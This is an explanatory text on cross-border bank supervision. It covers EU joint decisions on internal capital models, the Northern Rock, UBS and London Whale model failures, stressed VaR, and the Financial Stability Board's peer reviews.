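The Committee wanted supervisors to avoid repeating each other's work. If a group managed its risks centrally and used the same methods everywhere, the home supervisor would probably lead, and a host supervisor could choose to rely entirely on the home supervisor's approval. If a subsidiary used its own methods, or ran a business line for the whole group, its host supervisor might lead.

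Most of this depended on goodwill. The six principles set no deadline for agreement and no procedure for settling disputes. Supervisors could put their arrangements in a formal memorandum or keep them informal. Hosts were to make only "reasonable" requests for information, but nobody was responsible for deciding what was reasonable. A host could also decline a method that the home supervisor had approved, for instance because the host's legal duties prevented it from accepting the method. The bank would then measure the same loans one way for the group's capital and another way for the subsidiary's.

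### The EU's six-month deadline

The EU added a deadline in 2006. The rule is now in Article 20 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/100* (2016) fills in the details:

1. The parent and its subsidiaries apply together, to the home supervisor only. It forwards the application to the hosts within 10 days.
2. Home and hosts have six weeks to check that the application is complete. A host that does not reply counts as satisfied. If something is missing, the bank supplies it and a new six-week check begins.
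3. The supervisors have six months to reach a joint decision, starting on the day the home supervisor received the last missing piece. They cannot extend or suspend this period, so the completeness check can use up almost a quarter of it.
4. They agree on a timetable and divide the work. If a bank manages loans in one country that it made in another, the supervisors of both countries get separate tasks. The home supervisor settles any disagreement about the timetable.
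5. Each supervisor writes a report saying whether to grant permission, on what conditions and why. The home supervisor turns the reports into a draft decision, which becomes a joint decision only when every host has agreed in writing.
6. Until the six months are up, any of the supervisors can refer a dispute to the European Banking Authority (EBA). The EBA has one month to decide, and the home supervisor must follow its decision.
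7. If there is no agreement and no referral, the home supervisor decides alone, normally within another month. It must take the hosts' views into account, but they have to apply the result.

The same steps apply when a bank wants to make a material change to a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2338* (2025) updated the list of permissions that need a joint decision and removed operational-risk models, which EU banks can no longer use to calculate capital requirements.

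The final step affects bargaining in all the earlier ones. A home supervisor that refuses to compromise gets its way after six months, unless a host is willing to bring a formal case against an authority it must work with again the next year.

### A dispute over mortgages

Suppose a group in country A owns a bank in country B that holds €20 billion of local mortgages. Both countries are in the EU but outside the euro area. On 1 March the group applies to use one mortgage model everywhere. The model estimates a 0.6% probability of default (PD) for the mortgages in B.

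The host supervisor thinks 1.2% is closer to the truth, because the bank's data cover only years of rising house prices and leave out B's last property crash. The home supervisor replies that B has since tightened its lending rules, so defaults from before the crash are a poor guide to today's borrowers. Both arguments are reasonable, and the supervisors can't use the bank's recent data to decide between them.

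For mortgages, the Basel formula fixes the correlation between borrowers at 15% and has no maturity adjustment. If the bank loses 20% of a loan when the borrower defaults, the two estimates lead to these results:

| | Bank's estimate | Host's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Risk weight | 17.7% | 28.3% |
| RWA | €3.5 billion | €5.7 billion |
| Capital at 8% of RWA | €283 million | €452 million |

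The difference is €169 million. If the group has €40 billion of capital, that is 0.4% of it, and the home supervisor may see little reason to delay a model that works well elsewhere. If the subsidiary has €1.5 billion of capital, the same difference is 11% of it.

The two supervisors might agree in July to approve the model on condition that the bank uses a PD of at least 1% in B until it has added the crash years to its data. If they cannot agree, the host has until the end of August to refer the case to the EBA. If it does not, the home supervisor can approve the 0.6% estimate in September, and the host must accept it.

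The home supervisor makes the final decision on the model, but the host could still get the capital another way. Every year the supervisors of an EU group try to agree on how much capital the group needs above the legal minimum. If they fail, each host sets the figure for its own subsidiary. The supervisor in B could therefore demand extra capital for risks it can show the model misses.

### The ECB as home and host

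Many of these negotiations became unnecessary when the ECB took over supervision in November 2014. If A and B both used the euro and the group were large enough, the ECB would supervise both the parent and the subsidiary, and would decide on the model without needing the agreement of B's national supervisor. That supervisor would instead have staff on the ECB's team for the bank and one vote on the ECB's Supervisory Board.

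National interests persist in such an arrangement. EU law requires the members of the EBA's board, the heads of the national supervisors, to act only in the interest of the EU as a whole. But when the European Court of Auditors observed a meeting of that board in February 2013, most members stated their national positions. National supervisors also hold most of the seats on the ECB's Supervisory Board, but that board can settle a disagreement about a model by majority vote, while a joint decision needs every host's consent.

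Joint decisions remain necessary when a group has banks on both sides of the euro area's border. The ECB is the home supervisor of Austria's Erste Group, which owns banks in Hungary and the Czech Republic. It is a host supervisor of SEB's Baltic banks, because SEB's home supervisor is Swedish. Under the EBA's rules for settling disputes, the ECB has the same standing as any national supervisor.

### Fortis and the Icelandic banks

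Two failures in the autumn of 2008 showed what could go wrong between home and host, although capital models caused neither of them.

Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch group, agreed in 2007 to pay about €24 billion for its share of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. By late September 2008 it was losing deposits and could not borrow. Over a weekend, the governments of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to put in a combined €11.2 billion. The withdrawals continued, and within a week the Dutch government had bought the Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion, leaving Belgium to deal with most of the rest. Belgium sold control of its part to BNP Paribas, which renamed it BNP Paribas Fortis.

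The Belgian and Dutch supervisors had worked together on Fortis for years. When the crisis came, they still judged the bank's condition and the urgency differently, despite sharing information. Each government then protected its own depositors and taxpayers.

In Iceland's case, the host supervisors had too little power from the start. Landsbanki, one of the three large banks that collapsed that October, had collected savings online in Britain and the Netherlands under the name Icesave. It took these deposits through branches, which are legally part of the parent bank. Under European rules, Iceland's supervisor was responsible for Landsbanki's solvency, and Iceland's deposit insurance fund was responsible for covering the savers. The British and Dutch supervisors had some say over the branches' liquidity but none over the bank's capital or its models.

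The Icelandic fund could not pay depositors, who included more than 300,000 British savers with Icesave accounts. The British and Dutch governments compensated them and then spent years recovering the money. Kaupthing, another of the three, also owned a British subsidiary, and British supervisors could set that bank's capital and inspect it. These powers did not prevent its failure but made it easier to handle, and the authorities moved its online savings accounts to another bank within a day.

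### Supervisory colleges

In November 2008 the G20 leaders called for a supervisory college for every major cross-border financial institution. A college is a standing group of one bank's supervisors, with no staff or legal powers of its own. The home supervisor chairs it and sets the agenda. In the EU the other members are the supervisors of the bank's subsidiaries and significant branches, with central banks and non-EU supervisors where appropriate. Members exchange confidential information about the bank under a written agreement, so a non-EU supervisor can join only if its confidentiality rules match the EU's.

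A large group may have operations in dozens of countries, and it is hard to have a frank discussion in a meeting of all their supervisors. Many home supervisors therefore hold a core college for the host supervisors of the most important subsidiaries and a general college for all the supervisors. This works well for the core members, but a subsidiary that is small for the group can still be one of the largest banks in its own country, and its supervisor may then be left out of the meetings that matter most to it.

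The Basel Committee's *Principles for effective supervisory colleges* (2014) replaced an earlier set from 2010. According to the consultation draft, *Revised good practice principles for supervisory colleges* (Basel Committee, 2014), the main changes included more emphasis on year-round information sharing and a clearer expectation that home supervisors would balance keeping the core college effective against involving other host supervisors. The Basel Committee (2017) later found that colleges had become better at sharing information, assessing risks together and preparing for crises. But legal limits on sharing information remained, supervisors were short of staff, and home and host supervisors still expected different things of each other.

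### How well colleges and mediation work

In 2014 the European Court of Auditors published the first independent check of colleges in the EU, which found that several had spent more time on procedure than on risks. Home supervisors told colleges how their banks were progressing in the EU-wide stress test, but members rarely discussed the results. Supervisors used the EBA's online platform mainly as an archive, though it was built for continuing discussion. They often preferred to talk in pairs, which meant that some authorities in a college of up to 20 could miss important information. The EBA had six people to monitor the 44 largest colleges.

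The EBA's own assessment for the same year was more favourable. Its *2014 Annual Report* rated discussions as good in 73% of colleges and in need of improvement in 4%. The joint assessments of a bank's risks were weaker, with 50% rated good and 23% in need of improvement. The ECB's arrival as a supervisor also disrupted the work, and only 7 of the 22 colleges the EBA was following closely had finished their joint decisions by the end of the year.

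The EBA's *Supervisory Convergence* (2026) lists 47 colleges, two of them for groups from outside the European Economic Area. In 2025 EBA staff followed six colleges closely and attended nine meetings. They rated cooperation as good overall, but home supervisors sometimes did most of the sharing and challenging. Some members received documents only shortly before a meeting. Discussions mostly covered the group one subsidiary at a time, and some colleges agreed parts of their capital decisions in writing, with little debate about the numbers. The EBA had chosen the six partly because it expected room for improvement, so the average college may do better. None of the nine meetings was about permission for a model, so this is indirect evidence of how colleges make those decisions.

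Supervisors hardly ever ask for a binding ruling. The auditors found that none had done so by the time of their audit, although EU law then allowed it in only a few kinds of dispute. Some supervisors told the auditors they did not want to take disputes to the EBA at all. In 2014 the EBA handled two binding cases and two non-binding ones, and the supervisors settled all four during or before conciliation, when the EBA tries to broker an agreement. The EBA received no requests in 2025.

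The EBA's *Mediation* page lists only two binding decisions, neither of which concerned an internal model. The first settled a dispute between the National Bank of Romania and the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that plans for the failure of large euro-area banks (EBA, 2018). The second, in 2023, settled a dispute between the Spanish and Belgian deposit insurance funds.

This record could mean that supervisors nearly always agree about models, perhaps because the threat of a ruling makes both sides reasonable. It could also mean that hosts give way. The second explanation deserves some weight, because the home supervisor prevails by default, hosts are often the quieter members of colleges, and some supervisors have said they dislike escalating. Nobody publishes the hosts' objections or the reports behind joint decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how often a host accepted a model it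 thought too optimistic.

### Where a host can refuse

Outside the EU, the 2003 principles still describe the situation fairly well, and no law makes a host supervisor accept the home supervisor's decision. The host can reject the group's model for a local subsidiary, approve it with a margin for error, or require the standardised approach.

When Britain left the EU, it moved from joint decisions to deciding alone. The British version of Article 20, *Joint decisions on prudential requirements* (2013), lost its joint-decision paragraphs on 31 December 2020. The Spanish group Santander, for example, owns a large British bank. Before that date, a joint decision could settle which models the British bank used, and the home supervisor had the final say. The Prudential Regulation Authority now decides alone for the British bank, and the ECB decides for the group.

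EU supervisors can still consult a non-EU host when a bank wants to use a model on loans in that country. The host's contribution goes into an annex to the home supervisor's report. The host has no vote, and it can see another supervisor's report only if that supervisor agrees.

A right to refuse a model that the home supervisor has approved protects a host that has reason to distrust that supervisor. It also burdens the bank with a second set of models and inspections, and it does little for a host without specialists who can judge a model. Such a host can either rely on the home supervisor's approval, which it cannot check, or insist that the bank use the standardised approach, which takes far less expertise to supervise.

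## Northern Rock, the 2008 crisis and the London Whale

Banks received the first IRB permissions just as the credit crisis was beginning. One went to Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, eleven weeks before it became the first British bank since Victorian times to suffer a serious run.

### Northern Rock's lower requirement

On 29 June 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks until 2013, approved Northern Rock's model after two and a half years. The risk weight on the bank's home mortgages fell from 50% to 15%, according to *Shattered on the Rock?* (Milne and Wood, 2008). At the 8% minimum, the capital required for a £100,000 mortgage fell from £4,000 to £1,200. On 25 July the bank raised its interim dividend by 30.3%. Its chief executive, Adam Applegarth, later told members of parliament that the lower risk weight was part of the reason. The bank also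 planned to buy back shares, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%*.

Under the Basel formula, a mortgage gets a 15% risk weight if the bank puts its probability of default (PD) at just under 0.5% and expects to lose 20% of the loan in a default. Northern Rock reported arrears at less than half the industry average, which seemed to support a low PD. But British house prices had been rising for a decade, and the bank had grown so fast that about a third of its lending was less than two years old and had had little time to fall into arrears. Milne and Wood add that about a quarter of the lending had gone to first-time buyers and others with little equity in their homes.

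The arrears figures were also false. Staff in the debt unit felt pressure to keep them at half the industry average, and from 2005 they left out loans where a court had granted the bank possession of the home but the bank had not yet taken it. By January 2007 they had left out 1,917 loans, according to the Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2010) to David Baker, the deputy chief executive. Including them would have raised the reported arrears rate for 2006 from 0.42% to 0.68%. Staff also took loans out of arrears by adding the missed payments to the debt. A second *Final Notice* (2010), to the credit director Richard Barclay, reports that they did this by hand an average of 6,870 times a month, and that a significant but unknown share of these changes broke the bank's own policies. The FSA fined both men.

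Neither notice connects the arrears figures with the capital model, but errors in such records can affect capital requirements. If the PD in the example above had been too low by the same ratio, correcting it would have raised the risk weight from 15% to about 21% and the capital requirement by about 40%.

The FSA relied on the false arrears figures to judge the quality of the loans, but the bank's stress tests also gave it reason to worry. It reviewed them in May 2007 as part of the model application. In July, after granting permission, it told the bank it was very unhappy with the scenarios and wanted more work on a sudden loss of funding. Applegarth thought the request was mainly about credit risks, such as a 40% fall in house prices. The bank still went ahead with its dividend announcement.

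In 2006 an FSA panel also extended the gap between major reviews of Northern Rock from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). After an internal audit, the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, admitted that its supervision of the bank had fallen below an acceptable standard. He said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome, according to Langton's *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (2008).

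### What funding caused and what the model caused

The run came from how Northern Rock borrowed. Retail customers supplied 62.7% of its funding in 1997, but only 22.4% by the end of 2006. Most of the rest came from selling securities backed by its mortgages and from borrowing in wholesale markets, and about half of the wholesale borrowing was for less than a year. Those markets froze on 9 August 2007. Northern Rock could not find buyers for a £5 billion sale of securities due on 17 September, and asked the Bank of England for an emergency loan.

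The BBC broke the news on the evening of 13 September. Customers withdrew £4.6 billion in a few days, until the government guaranteed their deposits. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

Northern Rock would have faced the same £5 billion gap if its mortgages had kept their 50% weight. The interim dividend was worth only about £59 million, and the bank cancelled it in September. Milne and Wood think, though, that doubts about the mortgages made wholesale lenders more reluctant, so more capital might have helped a little. The model may have done more harm by taking up the supervisor's time. The economist Willem Buiter argued that the FSA focused more on capital than on whether a bank could keep borrowing, and the model application, which took more than two years, dealt only with capital. The Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* mainly blamed the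 directors' "reckless business model", but also found that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty.

The model's weakness showed in 2008, when Northern Rock lost £1.4 billion, mostly on home mortgages, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). Its mortgage book was £91 billion at the end of 2007, and a 15% risk weight on that requires about £1.1 billion of capital. The comparison is rough, because the loss included other items, and the nationalised bank was encouraging customers to take their mortgages elsewhere, which the safest borrowers could do most easily. But the IRB formula is meant to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand, and 2008, when house prices fell by 13.5%, was a bad year but not nearly that rare.

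The bank's forecasts did no better. In March 2008 the Treasury approved a business plan, based partly on stress tests the FSA had required, that forecast a 2008 loss of £463 million even in a recession. By July the managers were asking for £3 billion of extra capital.

### UBS and the mortgages that hardly counted

At UBS, the most dangerous positions barely appeared in the risk figures. One of the bank's trading desks turned mortgage bonds into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which pay investors in order of seniority. The desk kept much of the "super senior" layer, which loses money only after every layer below it is wiped out. By September 2007 it held about $50 billion of these positions.

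UBS explained what went wrong in its *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (2008). Its lawyers and internal auditors prepared the investigation behind it with outside law firms and accountants, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. The desk had bought protection against the first 2 to 4% of losses on many of its super senior holdings. Its analysis of past prices suggested that this would cover any loss. The risk system therefore treated these holdings as fully hedged and counted them as zero, so the desk could buy more without using up its VaR or stress-test limits.

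The price history behind the VaR covered five years, much longer than the one-year Basel minimum. All five were good years for American housing, so the extra years added almost no information about the effects of a housing crash.

The super senior holdings accounted for about half of the $18.7 billion that UBS lost on American mortgages in 2007. They lost nearly a fifth of the $50 billion, compared with the 2 to 4% that the desk had thought sufficient. For the holdings that UBS counted as hedged, the loss cannot be expressed as a multiple of the VaR, because their modelled risk was zero. By April 2008, UBS had written down $37.4 billion in nine months, the most of any bank at that point, according to the Associated Press's *UBS will write down $19 billion* (2008).

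*Risk* magazine's *UBS report lists failures in risk management* notes that UBS's own analysts were warning about subprime mortgages in 2007 while its CDO and mortgage-bond traders were asking for higher risk limits. The Federal Banking Commission (EBK), the Swiss regulator at the time, investigated the 2007 losses and concluded that UBS's top managers did not grasp the size of the exposure until August 2007 (EBK, 2008). UBS's risk figures left out most of the exposure, so a supervisor who relied on them had little chance of finding it either.

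In October 2008 the Swiss government put 6 billion francs into UBS, and the central bank agreed to take up to $60 billion of UBS's bad assets. The banking regulator, the EBK, then raised the capital requirements of both big Swiss banks and added a minimum ratio of capital to total assets. That ratio ignores risk weights, so a bank cannot reduce the capital it must hold under it by deciding that a position is safe.

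In *The Turner Review* (2009), the FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, argued that VaR falls when markets are calm, so banks can take larger positions with the same capital, and many do so at once. Like the academics who criticised Basel II in 2001, he warned that these banks then all try to sell together in a crisis. He proposed raising the capital required for trading to several times its existing level.

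### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase came through the 2008 crisis better than most of its rivals, and its risk managers had a good reputation. Its Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. A small team in London also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies default. The portfolio's net face value grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. Rivals called the trader behind it the London Whale. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

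The growth began in December 2011, when the bank told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets to save capital. Selling the positions would have been expensive, so the traders bought others that were supposed to offset them. In January 2012 the CIO went over its own VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. At the end of January the CIO switched to a new VaR model. Its VaR dropped from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach, and the traders kept buying.

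The CIO had wanted a new model since 2011, before the breach, because its staff thought the old one overstated the risk. JPMorgan's own task force found, in its *Report Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), that an analyst who had never developed a VaR model wrote the replacement with little support. The new model ran on a chain of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. The bank's model reviewers approved it after limited backtesting, on the understanding that the CIO would automate it, but the CIO did not.

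The most striking mistake was in a formula for changes in credit prices. The analyst meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new values, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum. If a price goes from 100 to 110, the change should be 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%. The task force thought this had probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the VaR. The bank found the mistake only after the losses, which included about $400 million on 10 April alone. It went back to the old model in May, and then restated the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

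VaR was one of several warnings. A US Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits in the first four months of 2012 (*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, 2013). In February, another of the bank's models projected that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk officer at the CIO said the numbers looked like garbage. The projection was close to the final loss, though partly by luck, because the portfolio was still growing at the time.

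The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main supervisor, had some of this information. In 2010 its examiners asked the CIO to document its investment limits better, and the head of the CIO objected strongly. In January 2012 JPMorgan told the OCC in routine reports about the VaR breaches and said that a new model would bring the figure down. The OCC did not ask why. The bank also told the OCC that the portfolio would shrink, when the portfolio was about to triple. For part of the spring the bank did not send some of its usual reports on the CIO, and the OCC took weeks to notice.

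Journalists wrote about the Whale's trades in early April. OCC examiners then questioned JPMorgan and at first accepted its reassurances. On 10 May the bank announced a loss of $2 billion. Four regulators later fined it a total of $920 million, about 4% of its record 2012 profit of $21.3 billion.

### Errors that banks share

Comparing banks is a good way to find one whose model is unusually optimistic, but it would not have worked on mortgages in 2007. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch also held tens of billions of dollars of super senior CDOs, and the ratings and price histories that made these CDOs look safe were largely the same everywhere. A supervisor who compared the banks' figures would have been reassured to see them agree. Shared errors are also the most dangerous kind, because the banks that make them need capital at the same time.

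People at all three banks found a way to avoid an inconvenient figure. At JPMorgan they changed the model, at Northern Rock they adjusted the data, and at UBS they bought protection that removed the position from the calculation. A supervisor who approves only the model can miss the other two methods. The timing of JPMorgan's change should have been enough to prompt questions, because a new model that halves the risk figure during a limit breach deserves closer scrutiny than one that doubles it.

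Supervisors of Royal Bank of Scotland, which needed £45.5 billion from the government, had mostly followed the FSA's procedures, unlike those at Northern Rock, but the procedures were inadequate. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) calls the capital rules of the time "severely deficient". It estimates that under the later Basel III definition the bank's core capital ratio at the end of 2007 was about 2%, compared with the 9.5% that Basel III would require. Better enforcement of the existing rules could not have closed that gap. The Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis* goes further, suggesting that the Basel rules had arguably made things worse by distracting the experts.

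The inquiries are good evidence of how a model and its supervisor can fail together, but they can't be used to estimate how often models fail, because these banks were investigated only after they lost enormous sums. There were no Senate hearings about desks that breached their limits hundreds of times and then made money, or about new models that halved VaR because the old ones really were too cautious. Estimating a failure rate requires studies that include banks where nothing happened. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were, since a risk officer who sees many alarming projections will rightly dismiss some of them.

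### Stressed VaR

The Basel Committee made its first repair in July 2009. A bank with a market-risk model now had to calculate its VaR twice, once with recent prices and once with prices from a year of severe stress for its current positions, such as 2007 to 2008. The Committee kept the 1996 formula for the first figure and added a matching charge for the second:

requirement = the 1996 requirement + the higher of (a) the latest stressed VaR and (b) multiplier × average stressed VaR.

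The new multiplier is also at least 3. The bank in the earlier market-risk example needed $94.9 million of capital before its exceptions. If its stressed VaR is twice its ordinary VaR, it needs another $189.7 million, which triples its total to $284.6 million. In the Committee's trial calculations, the 2009 changes together more than tripled the average bank's market-risk requirement. Most countries applied them from the end of 2011 and the United States from January 2013, after the Whale's losses.

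Stressed VaR was a good answer to the problem of calm data. The calculation keeps a year of market stress even when markets have been calm for a long time, so capital requirements no longer fall as far in a boom. Stressed VaR also limits the bank's freedom to choose a flattering period, although the bank still proposes the stress year and the supervisor has to approve it.

But the bank runs the stressed figure through the same model. A spreadsheet that halves volatility halves both the ordinary and stressed figures, and a position that UBS counted as zero would still be zero with 2008 prices. The Committee dealt with part of the UBS problem separately, by setting fixed capital charges for most securitised debt in trading books. A stressed VaR also can't be backtested directly, because it describes how today's positions would have fared in a past year. The supervisor can check the bank's ordinary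 VaR against its daily results, but otherwise has to rely on inspecting the model.

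## Peer reviews by the Financial Stability Board, from 2010

Stressed VaR repaired part of the capital formula, but a better formula helps only if countries adopt it and their supervisors enforce it. After the crisis, the G20 governments gave the FSB the job of pressing countries on both. The FSB cannot give its members orders, so it has them examine one another and publishes the results.

### What the members promised

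Under the January 2010 *Framework for Strengthening Adherence to International Standards* (FSB, 2010), the FSB's 24 member jurisdictions committed to implement international financial standards, have an IMF assessment every five years, publish the detailed results, and undergo periodic peer reviews. The FSB hoped for a "race to the top", in which members would encourage one another and set an example for everyone else. TWN reported that the leaders of the United States, Canada, South Korea, France and Britain backed the plan in a joint letter that year.

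Most members found publishing the hardest of these promises to keep. Twenty had already completed an IMF assessment, and China, Indonesia and the United States were going through their first. But only nine had published the detailed version, which contains the grades. Germany, Japan and Singapore were among those that had not.

### How a review works

A thematic review looks at one policy across all the members, and a country review looks at one or two topics in a single member, often to see what it has done about the IMF's advice. Neither kind covers a whole financial system, as an FSAP does. The FSB (2017) gives these typical figures in its *Handbook for FSB Peer Reviews*:

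| | Thematic review | Country review |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number per year | 1 to 2 | About 3 |
| Team, without FSB staff | 7 to 8 people | 3 to 5 people |
| Full-time work per person | 6 to 8 weeks | 5 to 6 weeks |
| Total duration | 9 to 12 months | 6 to 9 months |
| Main text of the report | Up to about 25 pages | About 15 pages |

The FSB's thematic review of public backstops, published in October 2026, shows the steps. Public backstops are temporary government or central bank funding for a large failed bank while the authorities reorganise it or wind it down.

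1. **Topic.** The FSB's standing committee on standards implementation, made up of its members, proposes topics. The Plenary, the FSB's decision-making body, endorses the list each year.
2. **Terms of reference.** The committee approves the scope. For a country review, FSB staff first consult the country about it. The FSB's *Thematic Peer Review on Public Sector Backstop Funding Mechanisms* (2026) set the terms for the backstop review on 23 February, and the FSB took public comments until 31 March.
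3. **Questionnaire.** Each member has up to two months to answer. The answers are the main evidence.
4. **Team.** Experts from the members' own authorities and from international bodies analyse the answers and ask for more detail. In a country review they also make a short visit. Their employers pay the costs.
5. **Draft.** FSB staff lead the writing. The countries concerned can correct errors and add their own comments.
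6. **Discussion.** The committee debates the draft. In a country review, the country attends and speaks first.
7. **Approval and publication.** The Plenary decides by consensus, but the *Handbook* defines this so that no single jurisdiction can block a clear majority. A country can ask the Plenary to delete highly market-sensitive information, but not passages that are only politically awkward. The backstop report came out on 9 October.
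8. **Follow-up.** One to two years later, a reviewed country sends the committee a short note on its progress. After a thematic review, FSB staff report on all the members together.

These reviews are small. By the *Handbook*'s figures, the team for a thematic review does 42 to 64 weeks of work, or about two weeks for each of the 24 jurisdictions. That is enough time to compare the members' answers and notice gaps, but not to check the answers against supervisors' files. If a review needs confidential information about banks, the national authority collects it, sometimes only with the bank's consent. The IMF's assessors in Switzerland, by contrast, read the supervisor's own reviews of banks' models.

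These limits matter most when the review is of supervision itself. In 2015 the FSB published a thematic review of how members supervised their systemically important banks. It found that supervisors had become more demanding since the crisis, with more stress tests and more frequent meetings with boards, and it urged them to set clearer priorities. According to the FSB's *Peer Review Reports*, the questionnaire collected "consolidated national responses", so each country in effect described its own supervision in one agreed answer. A supervisor can describe its methods honestly and still not know how well they work. Two years later the ECB began the on-site inspections that produced more than 5,800 findings on banks' models, many of them in models that national supervisors had approved. A questionnaire to those supervisors was unlikely to uncover faults they had missed.

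### Grades for public backstops

Under the 2017 *Handbook*, peer reviews do not give grades, because the IMF's assessments already do. The backstop review, however, graded members against Key Attribute 6, the part of the FSB's standard on failing banks that deals with funding.

A failed bank can need cash even after its shareholders and bondholders have absorbed its losses, because depositors and lenders may keep withdrawing money. If no one has arranged funding in advance, the authorities have to improvise, as the Swiss government did in March 2023 when it created a backstop for Credit Suisse by emergency decree. But a backstop that is too easy to use encourages banks and their creditors to take risks at public expense, so the standard also requires conditions on its use and a way to recover any losses.

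About half of the members had material shortcomings against the standard, according to the FSB report as quoted in Prime's *Большинство стран G20 потенциально не готовы к банковскому кризису* (2026). Fewer than half had a clearly defined mechanism that could provide enough cash in time. Only four of 19 jurisdictions (the United States, Britain, Japan and Hong Kong) complied fully, according to Caixin's *FSB评估全球银行危机处置机制 多地获“重大不合规”评级* (2026). Mainland China was materially non-compliant overall, including on the credibility of its funding and on preventing excessive risk-taking, but largely compliant on recovering losses. Its deposit insurance and financial stability funds were both below their target sizes, and the central bank had not finished working out how it would lend to the insurance fund. The EU also received a failing grade, according to *Q&A* (Wood, 2026), an interview with the FSB's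 secretary general, John Schindler.

This review is good evidence that a body run by its members, and deciding by consensus, can publish more than mild criticism, because it criticised China and the EU, two of the FSB's most powerful members. The grades also made the findings easy to report. Caixin put "materially non-compliant" in its headline, and few news outlets would have quoted a list of recommendations in theirs. It is too early to know whether the grades will lead any member to change its arrangements.

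The subject probably made grading easier, because a team can learn most of what it needs to know about a backstop from laws, fund balances and written procedures. It is much harder to tell from documents whether a supervisor recognises a bad risk model.

### Switzerland's review and what followed

The FSB published its review of Switzerland in February 2024, eleven months after the rescue of Credit Suisse. The FSB's *Peer Review Reports* describes it as a review of the country's "too-big-to-fail" reforms, the rules meant to let the largest banks fail without a taxpayer rescue. The review acknowledged Switzerland's progress but recommended giving the supervisor, FINMA, more resources and stronger powers to intervene early. It also called for better deposit insurance and a permanent public backstop.

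The Swiss government announced a broad package of reforms that April, after the FSB's review came out, including earlier intervention. The review at most helped FINMA argue for more powers, which it had already requested in December 2023, and the government was already preparing its own report on the crisis. Progress since then has depended on the Swiss parliament, and in October 2026 Switzerland was not among the four jurisdictions that fully met the backstop standard.

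The FSB was also late. The IMF had already criticised FINMA's legal basis in 2014, and a peer review that pressed the point before Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023 would have been far more useful than one that repeated it afterwards. The *Handbook* lets the FSB choose countries with known weaknesses, but it also tells the committee to take account of each country's circumstances, and some countries volunteer. Spain did so for its 2025 review, according to Finextra's *FSB recommends that Spanish financial sector further enhances its cyber resilience*. The recommendations were useful but unlikely to embarrass anyone. One was to create a single national channel for reporting cyber incidents.

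### A programme behind schedule

The FSB planned to cover every member in eight years by doing three country reviews a year. According to the FSB, it last reviewed the United States in 2013, so a second review was due by 2021 on that schedule. It planned reviews of China and Turkey for 2025, and of Canada, the EU, India and Saudi Arabia for 2026. Turkey's has been published, but China's is not among the recent reviews on the FSB's *Peer Reviews* page.

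Recent reviews have moved away from bank supervision. Those of Spain and the Netherlands dealt with cyber security, and those of France and Turkey with crypto-assets. A thematic review in October 2025 checked members against the FSB's 2023 recommendations on crypto-assets. Eleven jurisdictions had final rules, according to Payment Expert's *FSB says crypto oversight is local* (2025). Even those rules matched the recommendations only to a limited extent, especially for stablecoins (tokens designed to hold a steady value), as A&O Shearman's *FSB and IOSCO publish reports on implementation of global crypto-asset regulatory frameworks* (2025) explains.

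Turkey was one of the eleven, but its country review recommended that it establish a regime for stablecoins and strengthen supervision and enforcement. A thematic review that counts countries with final rules can therefore make a member look more advanced than a closer examination would.

In June 2025 the FSB (2025) announced a review of its own monitoring, requested by the G20 and led by Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair. The interim report, *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), covered fifteen years of reforms, including those on bank capital, derivatives and banks that are too big to fail. According to the FSB's summary (2025), it concluded that members had not fully achieved "full, timely and consistent" implementation. In its annual report, the FSB (2026) went further and described a slowdown, adding that the next phase of the review would look for the causes. According to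 the FSB's *Reports to the G20*, a second report, in 2026, considers how the FSB's policymaking could improve implementation.

This is a frank admission from a body whose members promised in 2010 to lead by example. Implementation slowed while the reviews continued, which suggests that pressure from peers was not strong. Peer review may still have helped, since countries might have done even less without it.

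### How much pressure the FSB can apply

FSB members must undergo peer reviews as a condition of membership, but they do not have to follow the advice. If a country is slow to act on it, the *Handbook* allows the FSB to send a letter from its chair, discuss the matter with the country in the Plenary, and finally publish its concerns. It does not provide for fines or restrictions on the country's banks.

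The FSB took a tougher approach in 2010, threatening to name non-cooperative jurisdictions by the end of the year. It ranked countries by financial importance and looked at their IMF grades on a short list of principles, mainly about sharing information with foreign supervisors. A country graded at least largely compliant on all of them, or all but one, needed no further examination. The others entered a dialogue with the FSB, which could offer technical help or, if that failed, publish their names. In November 2011 the FSB named Libya and Venezuela, neither of which was an FSB member or an important financial centre.

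The threat of being listed may have persuaded other countries to cooperate before the list came out, so the number of countries named may understate the initiative's effect. But the initiative covered only cooperation between supervisors, so a country that shared everything it knew about its banks could stay off the list even if it supervised them badly.

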